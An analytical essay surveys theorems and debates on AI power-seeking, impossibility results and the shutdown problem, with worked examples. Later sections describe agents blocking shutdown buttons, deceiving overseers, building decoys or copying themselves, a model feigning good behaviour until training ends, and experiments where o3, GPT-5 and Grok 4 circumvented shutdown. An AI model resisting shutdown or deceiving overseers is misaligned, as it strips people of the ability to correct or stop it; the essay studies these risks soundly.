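*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the thesis a mathematical form. Shah, a co-author, had argued that an agent can maximise utility without having dangerous goals.

The power-seeking theorems use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. Each state has a reward, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward.

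Suppose a robot is standing at a junction. It can switch itself off for good or enter a hallway that leads to a charging bay and a loading dock. From the hallway, it chooses one of the two rooms and stays there forever.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy earns from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over some range of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

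If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the POWER of being switched off is 1/2, because the robot gets one random reward over and over. The POWER of the hallway is 2/3, because the robot can pick the better of two random rewards. Entering the hallway therefore counts as seeking power.

These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If the only reward function we consider gives 1 for being switched off and 0 for everything else, being switched off has the most POWER. To get a result that doesn't depend on one choice of rewards, Turner and colleagues list, for each reward function, every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. They call a claim true for "most" reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many entries support it as oppose it.

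We can do this by hand for the robot. Suppose only its average reward in the long run counts, so the junction and the hallway don't matter. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to "off", the bay and the dock. Switching off is best in the two cases where "off" gets the 3, and entering the hallway is best in the other four.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes switching off best, exchanging the rewards for switching off and for the bay produces one that makes the bay best. So every reward function that favours shutdown has at least one counterpart that doesn't. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which meeting a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive lets the player reach thousands of other outcomes. Under most reward functions over the game's states, it is best in the long run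 not to die immediately, even though most of these functions look nothing like the real scoring system.

This is not true by definition. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet with random rewards the first action is best only a third of the time.

Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They add that this doesn't prove superintelligent systems will seek power, since real agents see only part of their environment and are rarely optimal. Some reassignments of rewards are also more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although this may be hard.

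A designer who wants the robot to accept shutdown can use either of the two reward functions that favour it. The theorem is a reason to choose a reward function carefully, but it doesn't rule any of them out. The philosopher David Thorstad argues similarly in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that theorems with so few assumptions about designers establish at most that designers should use some judgement.

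### Dreamland

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose we replace the robot's "off" state with five harmless states in which it stays idle. It can move freely among the five but can never leave them. The robot could now settle in any of seven states, and one of the five harmless ones ranks first in 5 of every 7 orderings.

| What replaces the "off" state | Possible orderings | Orderings in which it is best | Its POWER with random rewards |
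|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original "off" state) | 6 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Two harmless states | 24 | 12 | 2/3 |
| Five harmless states | 5,040 | 3,600 | 5/6 |

The hallway's POWER is 2/3 in every row. So with five harmless states, the theorem that predicted the robot would avoid shutdown predicts it will tend to go and count sheep.

This is a small version of an objection in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad calls the harmless region Dreamland and offers defenders of the theorem two replies, both of which create problems for them. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could deal with the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would realise that the dream states are all much alike and would value them about equally. In that case, the number of states on each side doesn't predict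 what the agent will do, so the original count for shutdown no longer supports its conclusion either.

The second reply is more believable, but it shows that the theorem needs a premise about which differences between states matter to the system. If the five dream states must all have the same reward, we should treat them as one state, which brings us back to 2 orderings in 6. But if the robot also doesn't care which room it ends up in, we should merge the bay and the dock too, and switching off is then best in 1 ordering out of 2. A defender can answer that the outcomes available to a running system differ in ways that matter to many goals, while being switched off is much the same however it happens. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what the system has learned to care about, which we can't establish by counting states.

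Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem has a similar problem. It made every filter look equally good by averaging evenly over all labellings, much as the power-seeking theorems make shutdown look unattractive by counting reward functions evenly. In both cases, facts about the real system or its tasks can change the weights.

### From shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad's Dreamland argument is that the threat may not be durable, meaning that developers might be able to fix it easily. Thorstad also raises two other challenges to the theorem.

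One objection to using the power-seeking theorems to argue for catastrophe is that they support the wrong premise. The argument needs the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue something so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in Turner and colleagues' sense whenever it puts itself in a better position to save them.

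This is right about the argument for catastrophe, but a designer can't ignore a tendency to avoid shutdown just because it falls short of world domination. Anyone who plans to rely on an off switch needs to know whether the system will interfere with it.

Thorstad's remaining challenge is that an agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour something else. Suppose someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values they place on these two outcomes, they would rob her, so half of the arrangements favour crime. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, 18 of the 24 arrangements favour crime. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make anyone more likely to commit one.

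One defence of the count is that the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values if its training had gone a little differently. Whether this is true depends on the training. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training data to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, and offers a test of GPT-4o as evidence that even existing models understand such things. Asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research if its only goal were to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do while working on a long task, and a model can understand a moral reason without acting on it.

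In a section titled "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad concludes more generally that "technical assumptions about system architecture may play a major role" in making some power-seeking arguments work. Thorstad adds that we need premises about an agent's capacity to learn and the environment that trained it before we can infer its behavior from a claim about "most value functions". This is the critics' case against fully general claims, applied to a particular theorem. The premise about training is more useful here, because knowing which choices earned the robot rewards might rule out some of the six orderings, while knowing that it runs on a transformer would rule out none.

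### Randomly chosen desires

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested how much follows if we really do know nothing about an agent's desires. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and treats her desires as a random draw that meets three conditions:

- We expect every possible outcome to satisfy her equally well.
- For each outcome, she is as likely to like it more than expected as to like it less, by any given amount.
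- Learning how much she likes some outcomes tells us nothing about how much she likes others.

Under these conditions, in any single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer option A to option B as B to A, even if A is "acquire more computers" and B is "do nothing".

With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow's next result also assumes that outcomes are so detailed that different acts never lead to exactly the same one, and that the value Sia places on each outcome comes from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). Under these conditions, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. To measure this, Gallow squares the probabilities of an act's outcomes, adds them up and takes the square root. The result is 1 for an act whose outcome is certain, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. An act with a high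 score is more likely to be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, because its good and bad outcomes offset each other less. This makes it more likely to be the best option, but also more likely to be the worst.

This bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three available acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being chosen, which is 25 percent for three acts. This result depends on the detailed outcomes but not on the normal distribution.

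When decisions come one after another, Sia is more likely to make choices that lead to further choices. Suppose she sees one prize a day for five days and can take only one. If the normal condition holds, she will wait on the first day with probability 4/5, because four of the five prizes come later. Similarly, two of the three possible plans for the robot at the junction begin with the hallway, so it enters the hallway two times out of three, although it is equally likely to prefer each plan.

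But this is not a bias towards staying alive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her plans begin with roulette, so, other things being equal, she is more likely to play than to stop.

Gallow found one more bias, towards an agent keeping its current desires, and considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources, developing technology or improving one's own mind. In a comment on a draft, Gallow noted that one bias favours plans involving power, because there are more of them, and another works against them, because their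 results are less predictable, but had no idea which bias was stronger.

Of the conditions, real systems are least likely to meet the one that Sia's attitudes to different outcomes are unrelated. A system that has learned to like one clean room will probably like another. Gallow mentions that training Sia for a task might make her more likely to want to do it, and calls this a fair worry, but sets it aside for the sake of argument. The results therefore show how little we can predict from ignorance alone, but they don't show that a trained system will be unpredictable or safe. Gallow concludes that we need careful empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have.

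### Are optimal policies the right thing to study?

Ngo made a different objection to the power-seeking theorems in an online exchange with Turner, who had said that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo thought this depended on how the agent developed. A highly intelligent planner with no goals would probably start to seek power if it were trained on a random reward function, but an untrained neural network would probably get stuck early on and never learn to have goals. Developers choose the rewards at every stage between an untrained network and a highly intelligent planner.

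Ngo then argued that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The optimal policy for humans, for example, would be the arrangement of neurons best suited to having descendants. People with such brains would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, so studying them would not help predict what actual people do.

Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, and that anyone whose design is safe only because training stops short of that policy should have a good explanation of why it will. Turner also thought optimal agents were a sensible simplified case to start with, just as physicists might first treat a cow as a sphere and then work out which differences from a real cow matter.

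Ngo answered that the proofs cover almost none of the agents people use. Turner had already conceded in a footnote that the proofs apply to methods like the original Q-learning, not to those in practical use. Ngo's deeper complaint was that an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet than a skill, because it lists the best action for every situation, while an agent with limited time and memory has to do something quite different. If so, adding realistic details to the simplified model won't turn it into a model of intelligence.

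Turner's best reply also applies to imperfect agents. We can't predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov will open a game, but we can be confident that he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, a capable agent should notice this even if it is far from optimal.

Ngo's last objection was that the goals a network might learn are very different from the reward functions someone might write down. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters during training, might be good at producing agents that follow rules of conduct and bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes. The rule-following agents could earn high rewards without seeking power. Turner agreed that this was important but still thought the idealised theory was useful.

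Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that failing to listen had been a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems say something interesting, but about systems that plan using an internal utility function rather than about the best policy for a reward function. On this view, applying the theorems to a trained system requires looking inside it and establishing that it contains such a utility function.

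### Adding the missing premises

Turner had already tried to drop the assumption that agents are optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced it with retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its goal, can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. In one of their examples, the parameter has six settings, and the decision-maker chooses A under the first and B under the other five. A "stubborn" decision-maker, which chooses A under every setting, is not retargetable.

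The theorem covers many agents that are far from optimal. If the robot at the junction always chose the lowest reward it could find, it would still switch itself off in only two of the six orderings. Turner also showed that the result holds for agents that choose at random among all options above some threshold, and for agents that follow any other rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities.

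This weakens Ngo's complaint about optimality, but the theorem no longer applies to every system that does well, and someone has to check that a system can be redirected in the right way. Turner suggested testing the training process itself. If developers reward a simulated robot for moving right and it learns to do so, they can move the reward to the left and see whether a newly trained robot goes left. People can test this condition, which is a clear advantage over the earlier theorem.

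Thorstad's point about rearranged values still applies. Five of the six settings lead to B, but a developer who sets the parameter to 1 will get A every time. When a commenter pointed out that people tend to choose natural, simple utility functions, Turner agreed that ignoring this was a limitation.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training more directly. They define the training-compatible goal set as the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and they assume that the agent learns one of these. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid it.

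The robot shows why this premise matters. Suppose its training never involved switching off, the bay or the dock. All six orderings fit that training, and if they are equally likely, the robot will switch itself off in a third of cases. Now suppose that it often had to choose between switching off and the bay, and that switching off always earned more. Only three orderings fit this training: off–bay–dock, off–dock–bay and dock–off–bay. Switching off is best in two of them, so this one fact about training doubles the probability of shutdown from 1/3 to 2/3, even though the robot's world is the same.

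Krakovna and Kramar's result covers fewer systems than the original theorem because it applies only to agents that have learned a goal that fits their training rewards. Ngo doubted that agents would always learn such a goal. The result is more useful to a designer, however, because it identifies something developers can change, namely which situations they include in training. It does not establish how likely training is to produce each of the goals that fit the rewards. Several goals may fit equally well even though gradient descent finds some much more easily than others.

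Ngo's own argument for worrying about power adds a premise about training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote, argues that many goals reward power-seeking and that training would reinforce such goals. Suppose a model has a goal its developers don't share, and can predict that they will penalise it for misbehaving. It behaves well and earns high rewards, and training strengthens whatever goals led to the good behaviour. Once the model detects that training is over, it may seek power more openly. This argument covers only systems that humans supervise and reward, but researchers can test it by comparing models with different training, which they can't do with a claim about most reward functions.

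### What defenders think survives

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, accepts part of the sceptics' case in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) but thinks the thesis contains an important truth. The paper defines power without assuming, as most of the earlier theorems do, that rewards add up over time. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. Staying alive usually meets this condition, because a living agent can always do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it were dead.

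Most real choices involve giving something up, though, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 60 percent, leaving 20 percent for each of the others. An agent that likes two outcomes equally and dislikes the third is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first position but has only an 80 percent chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 50 percent chance of getting it in the first position and a 60 percent chance in the second. We can't say which position an agent will prefer without knowing how easily it is satisfied.

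Other defenders don't rely on random goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human ability to override an AI agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about the agent's persistence. Gallow's objections to random desires therefore don't apply here. But the paper doesn't establish how strong the incentive is, and a designer needs to know whether it is strong enough to outweigh everything else the system has learned to care about.

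On the question of size, Tarsney replies that we may not need an exact number, since a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and says that those goals might predictably include values that discourage power-seeking.

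One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome they like. That much power is attractive for almost any goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to risk or give up too much to get it. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, the thesis may predict very little. Whoever deploys a system can affect which situation it is in, for example by limiting what it can reach and making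 sure others can stop it.

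## Impossibility results that rule out classes of design

An impossibility result proves that no system in a stated class can have a stated set of properties. A developer who stays inside the class therefore can't get all of those properties through better training, more data or different rewards, whereas the developer who wanted the robot at the junction to accept shutdown still had two of six reward orderings to choose from. Defenders of general claims have such results in mind when they reply that these claims rule out whole classes of design. Their best example comes from communication engineering.

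### Shannon's limit

Suppose a radio link carries ones and zeros, and noise flips 11 percent of them at random. If the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver goes with the majority, only 3.4 percent of the message bits come out wrong, but each use of the link carries only a third of a bit. With five copies, the error rate falls to 1.1 percent and each use carries a fifth of a bit. Repetition can bring the error rate close to zero only by slowing the message almost to a standstill.

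In 1948 Claude Shannon proved otherwise. Every channel has a capacity, which for this link is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

and p is the chance of a flip. When p is 0.11, H(p) is almost exactly 0.5, so the link can carry about half a bit per use. At any rate below that, some code makes errors as rare as we like, provided it works on long enough blocks of the message. At any rate above it, no code does. An engineer who insists on 0.75 bits per use will get at least 6 percent of the message wrong, however ingenious the code.

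This excludes infinitely many designs, including codes and machines that do not yet exist. To apply the theorem, an engineer needs to know that 11 percent of bits flip on the actual link and that the flips are independent. Anyone can check both by sending a known message and examining the errors. The theorem is general but still gives a precise answer, because the flip rate p is a variable in the formula, like mass and radius in Newton's theory. A claim about every possible code can therefore be useful for a particular link.

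The theorem does not identify a code that reaches the limit. Shannon considered codes chosen at random and showed that their average error was tiny, so at least one of them had to be good. Finding one that a receiver could decode in a reasonable time was a separate problem. Robert Gallager devised very good codes around 1960, but they needed more computing power than was practical at the time, and engineers neglected them for about thirty years. In 1993, 45 years after Shannon published the limit, a group in France presented turbo codes, which came close to it in practice.

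Shannon's limit was still useful in the meantime. An engineer whose code carried 0.2 bits per use knew that a better code was possible, while one who had reached 0.49 knew that further gains had to come from a stronger signal. Shannon had also proved that good codes exist, which gave people a reason to keep looking. Many impossibility results about AI, however, exclude some designs without establishing that any acceptable design remains.

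### When a limit works as a design rule

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, takes Shannon's theorem as the model for using impossibility results in AI. Under Guo's definition, an impossibility result encodes a design specification if it meets three conditions:

- Designers can compute the boundary from features of the system that they can observe.
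- Crossing the boundary worsens some defined measure of performance by a known amount.
- Respecting the boundary leads to a constructive rule about what to do.

Capacity meets all three. Engineers can compute it from p and work out the errors that come from exceeding it, and they know to use a block code at a lower rate.

Guo also mentions a theorem that any program, in any programming language, that sorts a million items only by comparing two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But someone sorting a million exam marks between 0 and 100 can count how many times each mark occurs, which takes one pass through the list. The theorem is useful to this person because they can give up one of its conditions, "only by comparing".

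Guo's main example concerns the Deterministic Horizon, the number of reasoning steps beyond which a transformer's accuracy collapses. Guo proves an upper bound on the horizon that depends on the network's number of layers and its width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network). The bound holds for every training method, given an assumption about the kind of reasoning the task requires. As a test, Guo trained a Llama model on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length. At twice the horizon, the training recovered only 3.2 percentage points of the lost accuracy.

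Across 12 models, the measured horizon lay between 19 and 31 steps. A designer can estimate it with the formula 2.74 × ln L × √(ln d), which gives about 27 for a network with L = 32 layers and a width of d = 4,096. For that network, the rule is to let the model write out its reasoning for up to 27 steps, add repeated checks between 27 and 54, and hand anything longer to an outside tool such as a planning program.

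The formula uses only layers and width, but Guo fitted the number 2.74 to measurements of the same 12 models rather than deriving it from the theorem. The proved bound grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the fitted formula grows much more slowly. If we double the layers to 64, the formula gives 33 steps, but the bound would permit the horizon to double. So the boundary a designer would use is a pattern measured in models such as GPT-2 and Llama-2, and anyone with a newer or much larger model should measure it again.

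This example supports the critics as much as the defenders, because it is precise only by being about one architecture. Guo's result about systems with several stages is closer to what the defenders want, since it holds however the stages are built. If a system finds documents with 90 percent success and then writes answers from them with 60 percent success, it succeeds 54 percent of the time overall, and swapping the two figures gives the same total. Nobody can tell from the 54 percent alone which stage to repair. Guo proves that diagnosing a system with k stages requires at least k independent measures. This advice is modest, but it applies to any such system and a builder can follow it immediately.

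Guo's conclusion that "every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule" is too strong. Guo counts the no-free-lunch theorem as a precedent, but a designer can't use that theorem to choose an algorithm without also knowing some fact about the tasks.

### Rice's theorem and programs that always stop

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a checker could do this, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that concerns what programs do, rather than how their code looks, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

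*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which we can adapt to safety. Suppose a checking program could always determine correctly whether another program will ever send a dangerous command. To find out whether some harmless program A stops, we write a program B that runs A and then, if A stops, sends a dangerous command. B is dangerous exactly when A stops, so checking B would tell us whether A stops. This is Turing's halting problem, which no program can solve for every A, so the checking program can't exist.

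The theorem covers neural networks because computers run them as programs. It rules out an alignment checker that accepts any AI system and always returns the right verdict. But some programs can still be checked. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly harmless. A checker can also answer "don't know" in some cases and be right whenever it gives a definite verdict. Programmers already use similar tools, which reject any program they can't show to be free of certain errors and so reject some programs that are fine.

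The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers stop trying to verify arbitrary models after training. It recommends that they instead start with a set of components and operations that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

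The simplest case Melo and colleagues consider is a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always stops. If the input is L bits long, someone could in principle verify the network by trying all 2^L inputs. At a billion inputs per second, this would take about a millisecond for 20 bits and about 38 million years for 80 bits, and the prompts people give to language models are far longer than that. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve in practice.

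Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter, a second program called the judge that examines each output before anyone sees it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a safe default reply. This works for any model that always stops, whatever its architecture, and doesn't require a search through the possible inputs. However, the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. A developer can easily write a judge that rejects any thermostat setting above 25 degrees, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every attempt to manipulate a user. Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

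Agents create further problems because they call a model repeatedly. The judge might approve each of a hundred small bank transfers that together empty an account. The agent might also keep calling the model forever, even though each call ends. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps.

They argue that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but this also requires a limit on the size of the input. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs another program for n steps, and then stops, sending a dangerous command only if the other program finished within those n steps. It halts for every n. But a general method for deciding whether such programs are dangerous for some n would again solve the halting problem. Their example avoids this because its inputs have a fixed length.

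Halting does not make a system aligned either, as Melo and colleagues point out, because a program can reliably do something harmful and then stop. The theorem excludes the plan of training whatever works best and relying on a universal checker to certify it. Their alternative may be good, but it depends on whether developers can build useful AI from verified parts, and a theorem about arbitrary programs provides no evidence about that.

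### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Rice's theorem gives a designer very broad guidance, which is to stay within some class that people can check. Thornley's work on shutdown is more specific. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about why this is difficult. They concern an agent's preferences and apply to any architecture.

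In the first theorem, an agent believes that the shutdown button has, say, a 50 percent chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10 percent if it tries to block the button, and 90 percent if it tries to get the button pressed. If the agent prefers what will happen when it stays on, it tries to block the button, because that gives it the best chance of staying on. If it prefers what will happen when it shuts down, it tries to get the button pressed. The result holds for any three probabilities in the same order, even if the agent's preferences don't fit a utility function.

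The second theorem shows why it is hard to design an agent that has complete preferences, with no gaps, and doesn't care whether it shuts down. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. It can run for a short or a long time, finding between 0 and 5 facts either way, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one.

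Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three. It prefers a long run with four facts to a long run with three, so it must also prefer the long run with four to the short run with three. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 pairs and must have a preference about the rest. By the first theorem, it then has a reason to interfere with the button in many situations.

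The third theorem implies that a patient agent may interfere with the shutdown button even though doing so usually takes time and resources. An agent has to be fairly patient to be useful, so it should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Suppose it can either find 50 facts today and then shut down, or spend today blocking the button and find 101 facts tomorrow. If adding a final day with no facts makes no difference to the agent, it will give up the 50 facts to stay on, and a more patient agent would give up more.

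The table lists the main conditions. The first theorem uses the first six, and completeness and patience come in with the other two.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | What Thornley concludes about dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available | Shows some promise, but a known scheme of this kind fails in several ways |
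| Backward induction | It predicts its next choice and takes this into account now | An agent that can't think one step ahead would hardly be useful |
| Indifference to button manipulation | It cares about results, and not about whether it interfered with the button | A natural candidate, but developers could not be confident in the training |
| Indifference to certain shifts | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it | Hard to see how this would help |
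| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | Hard to see how this would help |
| Better chances | It prefers a higher chance of the better prospect | Agents need this to act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Completeness | It has no gaps in its preferences | Still under investigation in 2024 |
| Patience | It will sometimes accept less now for more later | Every degree of impatience makes the agent less useful or less patient agents still manipulate cheaply |

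To be sure that an agent won't interfere with the shutdown button, a designer must be sure that the agent violates at least one condition of the first theorem or has no preference about the button. The theorems are useful because they replace a vague worry about shutdown with a short list of conditions. For each condition, a designer can ask whether training could remove it and whether removing it would help. In 2024, Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

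An agent trained to dislike interfering with its shutdown button might learn not to block the button but still mislead the person who wants to press it, build a decoy, or make a copy of itself without one. Developers can train against each trick they think of, but they can't tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion or a list of forbidden tricks, or whether the aversion would hold if the agent had an unusually attractive opportunity to interfere.

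An agent that gives up completeness can have gaps in its preferences, like the traveller with no preference between Oslo and either trip to Rome. The proof of the second theorem treats any lack of preference as exact indifference, so it doesn't apply to an agent with gaps. Such an agent can prefer five facts to four in a short run, and five to four in a long run, and have no preference about any of the 36 pairs. Researchers call this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens from start to finish.

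*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats incomplete preferences as a requirement. It models shutdown as a game between a person and a machine. The goal is a machine that never has an incentive to block a shutdown the person requests.

A design must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions to escape them, but that doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one might choose at random, and so block the button half the time when blocking has no drawback. If blocking always has some drawback, an agent that compares its options separately for each running time has a reason to leave the button alone. A designer needs this extra rule as well as the lack of preference, and then has to train a real system to satisfy both.

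### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an attempt at this by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026). They trained agents in small grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time, collects coins, and can step on a button that makes the game last longer. Their reward function encourages the agent to vary how long its games last and to collect as many coins as possible in the time it has.

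The agents were scored on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is −Σ P(l) log2 P(l), where P(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, it reaches its maximum of 1 when both are equally likely. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the maximum available in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful in this sense and still incur a large loss. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Suppose the agent can collect at most one coin in the short game and two in the long game.

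| Agent | Chance of the long game | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average number of coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the button | 100% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Presses it nine times in ten | 90% | 0.47 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Fully neutral | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

All three agents have perfect usefulness, but the neutral one collects a quarter fewer coins than the first. If the long game allowed 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the first agent 100. Thorstad calls this a safety tax and notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of it. Part of the loss is intentional, since the designer wanted an agent that never gains by prolonging its own operation. But a delivery robot with no preference between recharging and running out of power would be a poor product.

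Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. The first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request matters because it is evidence that carrying on would have bad results, and because an agent may care about complying. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but it drops the food when told to. An agent like this violates the condition of indifference to button manipulation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Thornley would answer that developers can't yet tell whether training has produced such an agent. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what trained systems are like.

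Experiments give some evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the models were told to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5, 2 percent for o3 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply.

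These results fit Thorstad's view that a clear request makes a great difference. They are weaker evidence about the case that worries Thornley, in which a more capable system has more at stake than a list of mathematics problems.

### Two papers that condemn nearly every approach

Unlike Thornley's theorems, which leave a designer with conditions to work on, two papers by Jasper Yao leave almost nothing. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe policies are too rare to find, too hard to verify, impossible to learn from available data and too complicated to store, and that training for capability works against safety.

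The first of these arguments depends on a theorem that robustly safe networks have "measure zero", which means that they take up no volume in the space of possible parameters. In the proof, Yao uses a safety margin that measures how far a network is from unsafe behaviour, and states that this margin changes continuously with the parameters. But then a network with a positive margin stays safe when its parameters change slightly, so safe networks of this kind do take up volume, contrary to the theorem.

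A network with one neuron shows this. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, its output is wx + b when that is positive and zero otherwise, and it counts as safe if the output is always positive. With w = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 1. For any w between −0.4 and 0.4 and any b between 0.6 and 1.4, the output is at least 0.2. These values of w and b form a square with an area of 0.64, and all the networks in it stay safe even if x goes 0.25 outside its range.

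The set of safe policies does not look like measure zero in Yao's own simulation either, where 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 percent) had less than a 1 percent chance of causing harm. Such policies are rare, but developers don't choose networks at random. Training finds networks that can recognise a cat, even though hardly any random network can.

Another theorem in the paper makes safe policies far rarer by assuming that only one is safe. With four yes-or-no inputs there are 16 possible situations and 2^16 = 65,536 policies that answer yes or no in each, so under this assumption one policy in 65,536 is safe. But if safety requires a particular answer in three situations and either answer will do in the other 13, one policy in eight is safe. The fraction of safe policies depends on how many situations are dangerous, and that depends on the application.

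The theorem about verification is much better. Yao turns any logical formula into a policy that acts safely on a combination of inputs exactly when the formula is true for it, so proving that the policy is always safe means proving that the formula is true for every combination. This makes verification coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a single failure, but a fast method for proving in every case that there are none would also solve a huge family of problems that have no known fast solution.

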